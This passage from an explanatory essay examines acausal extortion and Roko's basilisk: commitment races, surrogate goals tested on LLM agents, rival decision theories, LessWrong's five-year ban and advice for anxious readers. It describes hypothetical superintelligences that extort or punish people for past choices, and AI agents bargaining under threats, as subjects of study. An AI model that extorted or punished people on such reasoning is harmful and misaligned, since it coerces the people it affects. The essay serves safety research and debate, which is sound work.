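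The author soon became less confident, partly because an agent might accidentally imagine the other agent accurately enough to be influenced by its threats. The author still gave the solution a 75% chance of working, but three days later described a "potentially fatal flaw."

The flaw involves agents that have committed themselves never to negotiate, which the post calls "rocks with ultimatums." You might decide to give in only to rocks that committed themselves before they could have known you would. That would save you from fighting them, and it wouldn't encourage anyone to become a rock, because your decision couldn't have influenced them. But then becoming a rock without knowing whether it would work might be a winning strategy after all. The author now thinks the pie rule may still stop small conflicts from becoming disasters, but no longer thinks acausal influence is easy to resist.

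A commenter replied that refusing a rock punishes the earlier decision to become one, much as Elhauge's test applies to the earlier decision to make a commitment. If many unfair agents turned themselves into rocks and hid their origins, others would learn to suspect and refuse all rocks. The author thought this might be right, but noted that it works only if refusals can influence agents too simple to simulate the refuser. Such agents might still be able to imagine some simple part of the refuser's reasoning.

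Another possible solution is for an agent to commit now to refusing extortion, but wait to define extortion until it knows more about the agents it will be dealing with. The two AGIs with different ideas of bullying might avoid a war this way. But an agent in a commitment race fears learning about the others. If it expects to learn something that will make it give in, it may prefer to settle the definition immediately.

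Others doubt that intelligence alone would solve this. An agent that commits early gains bargaining power but can't respond to what it learns later. Some agents may start with beliefs that make waiting look too risky. Even if all agents learned the same decision theory, they might reason differently in other ways, so one agent's decision to make only fair demands wouldn't ensure that the others did the same.

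It could still be worth insisting on a fair share. Miller and colleagues imagine agents that have made themselves hate getting less than 80% of $100. If two of them meet, both get nothing. Suppose you will meet many opponents, and some have already bound themselves to take $80. If you always insist on half, you get nothing from those opponents and $50 from each of the others. If you accept whatever your opponents leave, those who can predict this will also demand $80, and you get $20 each time. Insisting on half is better unless more than 60% of your opponents have already bound themselves.

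### Surrogate goals

If she relies on refusal alone, a refuser still suffers the punishment when a threatener has misjudged her or wants to punish her. A surrogate goal is meant to make the punishment harmless, whoever carries it out. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, who lets an AI agent make decisions for him. Alice wants Bob to leave a local market and threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business if he stays.

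Bob can give his agent a surrogate goal of preventing Alice from burning $100, which it cares about as much as preventing her from spending the money on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. This costs her no more, and Bob's agent is just as likely to give in. But if it refuses and she follows through, Bob loses nothing. In the example with 100 threateners that each misjudge a refuser 1% of the time, the chance of at least one threat would still be 63%, but carrying it out wouldn't hurt the refuser if they all threatened the surrogate goal.

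Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this doesn't harm Alice, whereas a commitment never to give in would. Bob also doesn't have to work out in advance how likely she is to threaten him. Miller and colleagues describe a similar trick, in which an AGI that wants paperclips makes itself hate green ones. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal.

Surrogate goals don't stop extortion, because Bob's agent still gives in as often as before. For one to work, Alice must believe that the agent cares whether she burns money. Even then, she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, so Bob might need to make his agent slightly less likely to give in to the harmful one. A surrogate goal would also fail against someone who wanted to hurt Bob, such as Alice after she takes the pill that makes her hate him. A human target of an acausal threat can't easily make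 herself care about something harmless as much as being tortured.

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt a surrogate goal, using 101 scenarios and 20 responses to each. They compared a simple prompt, fine-tuning, and a three-step method that detected a threat to burn money, translated it into an ordinary threat, and responded to the translation. They also tried the three-step method with a model trained to do the translation. Fine-tuning came closest to making models respond to both kinds of threat alike. The three-step method was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. In 1,216 other situations involving burning money, the three-step method changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1–5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning.

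The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now old. Some tended never to give in to threats, so the researchers adjusted the prompts to get more varied responses. The experiment tested only how the targets responded, not whether a threatener would choose to burn its money instead of hurting someone.

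## Why do these debates stay unresolved?

Debates over acausal threats stay unresolved partly because nobody can test a threat from an AI that doesn't exist yet, the way researchers can test a surrogate goal by giving it to a language model and counting how often the model gives in to threats. People also use the same words for different things, and some disagree about how one should make decisions, which no experiment could settle.

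### What counts as "acausal"?

In Horosphere's discussion on LessWrong, one commenter took "acausal" to mean that no information can pass in either direction. On that reading, a threatener would know nothing about its target. It could only guess what the target was like from the whole range of beings that might think about acausal trade, and the target would be a negligible part of that range.

Horosphere used "acausal" for any influence that isn't only causal, and quoted LessWrong's description of acausal trade, which compares the traders to the predictor in Newcomb's problem. The table shows how much difference this usage makes.

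| Case | Does information about the target reach the other agent? | Acausal for the commenter? | Acausal for Horosphere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor in Newcomb's problem | Yes, before she fills the boxes | No | Yes |
| Roko's AI | Yes, through old records | No | Yes |
| A being in another universe | No | Yes | Yes |

The commenter argued that a being in another universe couldn't single anyone out, but Horosphere was afraid of an AI on Earth that could read old posts. Both could have been right, and the commenter eventually said that Horosphere's scenario wasn't acausal.

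The same confusion over the word "acausal" came up elsewhere in the discussion. One person argued that nothing the target did could change the threat because it was acausal, then added that the target's actions did matter but the blackmailer's couldn't affect her. Someone else answered that if the AI reasons about the target correctly, her actions determine what it concludes. Another reply was that functional decision theory isn't acausal and only takes fuller account of what causes decisions. Horosphere agreed that the term was misleading. Better terms would have saved them time, but they would still have disagreed about whether the AI would punish anyone.

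The participants also had different threats in mind. One commenter described a prisoner's dilemma in which people might each help build a cruel AI for fear that others would build it and it would punish those who hadn't helped. The commenter thought this was unlikely, because people would first have to agree to build AIs that extort instead of any other kind. Horosphere replied that this missed the worry, which was that an AI not designed to extort might still want people in its past to make its existence more likely.

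### One in 1,000 or one in 10 billion?

Horosphere and the commenter who thought the chance was closer to one in 10 billion were about ten million times apart. The commenter listed five things that would all have to be true:

- Enough information about the target's brain survives to recreate her.
- The AI finds it worthwhile to simulate her.
- It is angry enough about what she did to torture her instead of using the simulation for something else.
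- It is willing to torture someone who can no longer affect anything.
- No other powerful AI has a better use for the resources and stops it.

The commenter gave no figure for each step, but small disagreements about the steps can produce a huge disagreement about the chance of all five. If each step has a 1% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all five is one in 10 billion, compared with about one in 1,000 if each has a 25% chance.

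Horosphere mostly objected to the list itself. The AI wouldn't need to be angry, since it might punish people as a matter of policy. It also wouldn't need an exact copy of anyone, only a simulation good enough that the simulated person couldn't tell. Removing three of the five steps, at 1% each, would raise the estimate from one in 10 billion to one in 10,000.

Other estimates were lower still. One commenter recalled that Nate Soares, who helped develop functional decision theory, had answered "Flatly: yes" when asked in an earlier argument whether a superintelligence could push the relevant probability below one in 10²⁴.

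Evidence brings the estimates of people like these closer together only if it is more likely on one view than on the other. To move from one in 10 billion to one in 1,000, the commenter would need evidence about ten million times more likely if the threat were real than if it weren't. An AI in 2050 sends nothing back to the present, whether or not it will punish people. The lack of a message is therefore equally likely either way, and neither person has a reason to change their estimate.

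People in these debates have to rely on general principles about what to believe. *Winning isn't enough* (Clifton and DiGiovanni, 2024) argues that a record of success can't justify these principles by itself. Someone has to decide which past cases resemble the present one, and that decision already depends on beliefs about why the earlier guesses succeeded.

Several such principles seem to lie behind the LessWrong dispute. Horosphere thought a simple basilisk was more likely than one that tortures people for obeying the simple one. This is close to Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. The commenter who divided the chances among 10¹⁰⁰ possibilities apparently used a principle of indifference, which gives similar possibilities equal weight. Interstice thought we knew too little to say what extorters would want. This is closest to Clifton and DiGiovanni's preference for suspending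 judgement when other principles don't settle a question.

### Each decision theory has its own way of keeping score

Everyone agrees about the payoffs in Newcomb's problem. Yet Oesterheld (2017) observed in *Decision Theory and the Irrelevance of Impossible Outcomes* that the two sides disagree about the solution, even though it seems obvious to both. Oesterheld has also written that there is no agreed measure of which theory does better, even on a single problem.

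Mechanical blackmail shows why these debates stay unresolved. Suppose a blackmailer considers 10,000 people who would pay and 10,000 who would refuse, and predicts which they would do with 99.95% accuracy. She sends letters to those she predicts would pay, so 9,995 of the payers and five of the refusers receive one.

| What is counted | Payers lose | Refusers lose | Who does better? |
|---|---|---|---|
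| Average over everyone with that policy | $999.50 | $500 | Refusers |
| Average over those who receive a letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Payers |

All three agents can accept these figures. Fiona, who follows functional decision theory, cares about the first row, while Carl and Eve, the causal and evidential agents, care about the second once the letter has arrived. Anyone who says that refusers win because they are richer on average is assuming that the first row is the right one, which Schwarz denies.

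Learning from experience isn't a neutral test, because an agent has to choose what to record before it has learned anything, and that choice can change what it learns. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, shows that an agent ends up following evidential decision theory if it tries each action many times, records the rewards and keeps choosing whichever did best. In repeated Newcomb problems, it would learn to take one box. If it recorded what happened after each blackmail letter, it would learn to pay, as Eve does. If it instead compared whole years of paying with whole years of refusing, it would learn to refuse.

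Another approach is to look for a theory that makes its followers lose money. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives a scenario in which a causal agent makes one choice and loses money on average. In one such case, a seller offers two sealed boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take at most one. She has put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. She can't have predicted that he would buy both, so at least one box has no more than a 50% chance of being empty. If he treats the contents as fixed, that box is worth at least $1.50 on average, so he buys it. But whichever box he buys is empty 75% of the time, so he gets 75 cents on average for his dollar.

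A causal theorist could reply that this average, like the average winnings of one-boxers, counts the seller's prediction as if the buyer's choice had affected it. That reply is less convincing against Oesterheld and Conitzer's second scenario, in which a series of choices guarantees a loss, because a guaranteed loss looks bad however the outcomes are counted. But some philosophers treat a person at different times as separate decision-makers, and on that view none of them knowingly accepted a sure loss.

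Clifton and DiGiovanni argue that even if everyone agreed to reject theories that guarantee losses, this would rule out very little. Someone certain that the basilisk is real and someone certain that it isn't could both avoid every sure loss. Long-run success is no more useful as a test, because it requires many attempts with visible results. A target who wanted to learn from experience how future AIs respond to refusal would have to meet many of them and be able to start again after each mistake.

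Some LessWrong users have suggested a tournament in which agents with different decision theories meet blackmailers, predictors and rescuers in a simulated world. The result would depend on how often the designer chose to include each kind of problem. Bob's refusal policy, for example, does well against people who would threaten him only if he were willing to pay, but badly against enemies who have always hated him.

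Another user made up a "genetic decision theory", which treats anyone with the same genes as the same agent. It recommends cooperating with an identical twin because it assumes both twins will make the same move. By its own standard it beats causal decision theory, but nobody would take that as a reason to adopt it. A commenter objected that it fails an ordinary test, because real twins often choose differently and one could cheat the other. The user agreed, but replied that this showed the theory had made a false claim about twins, which is a different objection from saying it earns too little. That seems right, and it means people can rule out some theories by checking whether two agents really choose alike. But this check doesn't settle what an agent should do when everyone already accepts that the two choose alike.

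*Decision Theory Anti-realism* concludes that there is no well-defined fact about which decision theory is better. It compares the dispute to an argument about the best programming language, not one about the chemical structure of benzene. People can give good reasons for preferring one language, but those reasons depend on what they want it for.

### Which theory would a future AI follow?

Without an agreed test, people also find it hard to predict how a superintelligence would make decisions. One commenter told Horosphere that an AI that began as a causal decision theorist might well rewrite itself to take part in acausal deals, but only deals that started after the change. If it rewrote itself in 2045, it might come to punish people for choices they made in 2046, but it would have no reason to make itself punish people for choices they made in 2010, because those choices were already in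 the past when it made the change.

Horosphere replied that an AI might learn to reason acausally before it became superintelligent and then have no reason to stop. Horosphere added that the AI might care about how many possible worlds contain it, which would give it a reason to influence people who lived before it. The commenter answered that learning about a decision theory is different from adopting one, and that an AI wouldn't think this way unless somebody had built it to.

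Asking which kind of AI would do better can't settle this debate, because the two kinds would disagree about whether punishing past choices is worthwhile.

### What would have followed from a different answer?

Functional decision theory still has no agreed way to work out what would happen if the target's decision procedure gave a different answer. Suppose the procedure is a fixed program that always outputs "refuse" in response to this threat. Supposing that it outputs "comply" contradicts this, and in standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction. "If the program complied, the AI would spare her" and "if the program complied, the AI would torture her" would both count as true, so she couldn't use either to decide.

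The theory therefore needs another way to decide what would change along with her answer, and the choice can make all the difference.

Suppose 100 people have considered a threat, and 40 of them, including the target, would comply. The AI stands to gain and lose the same amounts as Alice and uses one policy for everybody, so it makes the threat if at least 34 would comply. What happens if the target refuses instead?

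| Whose answers change? | How many still comply | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Only hers | 39 | Threatens everyone and punishes her |
| Hers and those of five people who reason like her | 34 | Threatens everyone and punishes her |
| Hers and those of six people who reason like her | 33 | Makes no threat |

If the others were exact copies of her, their answers would clearly change with hers. But they may only have read the same posts and reached the same conclusion for slightly different reasons. Two people could agree about what each of the 100 believes and still disagree about which row applies.

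Horosphere compared the basilisk to Newcomb's problem, with the person imagining the AI as the predictor and the AI as the chooser. Horosphere said both depend on the same decision, which happens in "logical time" instead of physical time. Another commenter saw only a being that controls a simulation in the hope of influencing someone in the past to help create yet another being. The commenter gave the idea no weight and left the conversation, suspecting that they disagreed about how an imagined event could be responsible for anything. Horosphere said nothing in the exchange had explained why the fear might be mistaken.

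### Is it a prediction or a decision?

When Horosphere asked whether acausal extortion works, one commenter replied that there is no objective answer because "it's a choice you make". Only people who act on such threats give others a reason to make them. Horosphere then asked whether the commenter believed everyone always has that choice.

The commenter may have had a case like this in mind. Alice decides whether to commit to pressing the button if Bob refuses her demand. Bob has a policy of either complying or refusing, and each can predict the other.

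| | Bob's policy is to pay | Bob's policy is to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Alice binds herself | Alice: +$1,000, Bob: −$1,000 | Alice: −$500, Bob: −$10,000 |
| Alice makes no threat | Alice: $0, Bob: $0 | Alice: $0, Bob: $0 |

Two outcomes are stable, meaning that neither Alice nor Bob gains by changing alone. In one, Alice has bound herself and Bob pays. In the other, she makes no threat and he refuses. The same set of payoffs allows both outcomes, so it doesn't settle whether threats work. A prediction about whether Bob will pay helps determine whether Alice threatens him, because it affects whether the threat is worthwhile.

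Agreeing on a decision theory might not settle which outcome rivals reach. A commenter on *Which decision theory should we use?* pointed out that many games have several equilibria, and that choosing between them often means looking at the situation that produced the game. The commenter also doubted that any theory of individual choice would lead to equilibrium play in every game if everyone adopted it. LessWrong users knew how to design agents that cooperate and share the gains fairly, but only in special cases such as symmetric games. Threats aren't symmetric, since only one side can punish the other.

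The target can't make a threat fail simply by deciding that it will, since the AI may predict her badly or use one policy for everyone. The right answer may also depend on who is asking. One commenter argued that acausal extortion doesn't work because very few people will devote much thought and money to obeying an imagined threatener, but admitted that this wouldn't protect someone determined to obey one.

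### A subject that people couldn't discuss freely

Yudkowsky reacted angrily to Roko's post in July 2010. He deleted it and banned the subject from LessWrong for five years. The post had mentioned someone having nightmares about the idea, and he didn't want others to suffer the same way. He also worried that somebody might find a version of the argument that worked.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's ban on discussing Roko's basilisk on LessWrong made the idea much better known and led some people to think he must have believed it. For five years, the ban also kept the people best placed to explain what was wrong with the argument from doing so there. The LessWrong user Gwern complained that critics confidently described the basilisk's supposed victims without knowing any.

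In his 2014 explanation, reprinted in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, Yudkowsky says there are obstacles beyond his main objection that he won't discuss, in case that objection has a flaw. He adds that experts on dangerous information shouldn't even explain why a particular proposal fails, because someone might then repair it.

Withholding an argument is reasonable for someone who thinks the idea might be dangerous, but nobody can check an argument they haven't seen. Horosphere listed Yudkowsky's undisclosed reasons among six explanations for LessWrong's confidence, and suspected that Yudkowsky had mentioned them to stop people thinking about the subject. They will reassure people who trust him, but others will learn very little from them.

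Horosphere also withheld parts of the argument. When Interstice asked what a superintelligence would want people to do, Horosphere said it would want them to do whatever made its existence more likely, and refused to be more specific. Horosphere told another commenter that it might be better not to explain the main reason to expect acausal coordination. Interstice's strongest argument was that nobody knew what an extorter would demand, and because Horosphere refused to elaborate, readers couldn't tell whether Horosphere had an answer.

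Readers can also vote against a comment without replying. Horosphere asked people who had done so to explain what was wrong, since a low score doesn't show what their objections were. Horosphere's later post, *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, had a score of −8.

### When no answer is reassuring

Some people come to these discussions because they are frightened. Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, writes in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* that about once a month a new user arrives worried about the basilisk or something like it. Other users used to explain why there was no need to worry, and the newcomer would then ask about a special case the explanation hadn't covered. In Raemon's experience, no amount of explanation is really satisfying.

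Raemon thinks many people who are anxious about acausal threats are caught in a loop, where working on the problem keeps the anxiety going. Raemon's post recommends sleep, exercise, time with friends and talking to a therapist. Raemon guesses that depression or anxiety needing medical treatment is relevant in more than 30% of cases that last over a month. Raemon also suggests asking a friend to take the question seriously for one or two conversations, so that the anxious person can understand it well enough to move on. A commenter adds that a therapist can help with the anxiety without understanding acausal trade.

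Raemon offers this advice as first guesses, having never seen anyone go from really worried to not worried. One newcomer objected that telling people to stop worrying is like telling a depressed person to be happy. The reply was that a closer comparison would be a friend who disproves the reason a depressed person gives for being unhappy, but finds the person still depressed.

Being anxious doesn't make somebody's argument wrong, and several of these newcomers asked good questions. Raemon accepts that it is hard for people to tell whether their own fears are proportionate. The arguments that AI may kill everyone are probably just as bewildering to many people at first, and Raemon thinks those arguments deserve to be taken seriously.

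Advice to stop thinking about the subject can also be alarming. In the post, Raemon argues that if acausal trade is risky, thinking about it is dangerous, and if it isn't, worrying is a waste of time. Someone who is already afraid may mainly notice the first half. One reader had been thinking about acausal extortion for about ten months and still felt stuck after reading the post. They had come to believe that the ideas were dangerous to consider in detail, and they found Critch's account of acausal norms "a bit more scary", although Raemon had included it to help.

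Opinion is hard to judge from public discussions. People who find an answer convincing usually have no reason to keep posting, so those who still post are disproportionately the ones it didn't satisfy. But moderators often don't approve first posts from anxious newcomers, so many of their questions never appear.

### Is the question settled in practice?

Raemon knows about 100 people who take acausal trade seriously, and says they aren't worried about acausal extortion and mostly get on with their lives. On this view, the remaining disputes are interesting philosophy, but nobody has reason to comply with a threat. People can reach that conclusion for very different reasons. Some expect that a future AI wouldn't bother to punish past choices, some think refusal is the better policy, and others think we can't know what the AI would demand.

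Interstice argued more generally that when a strange argument is hard to evaluate, it can be rational to fall back on common sense, because fear can make a conclusion feel more plausible than it is. Horosphere replied that this amounts to trusting one intuition over another because more people share it, and that popular intuitions are often wrong about things humans didn't evolve to deal with, such as superintelligence.

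Horosphere is right that a majority can be mistaken, but most people's refusal makes threats less profitable even if their reasons are poor. If only one person in 100 would comply, a threatener with Alice's gains and costs would collect $1,000 and spend $49,500 punishing the other 99. It could still profit if each punishment cost less than about $10, so widespread refusal protects people less against an AI that can punish them cheaply.

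The practical consensus is also about humans, who can reasonably say they know too little about future AIs to bargain with them. The commenter who was "pretty worried" about extortion after AI is developed didn't expect that excuse to last, and thought that fully understanding the issue would require solving philosophical problems that people probably won't solve soon without a superintelligence's help.
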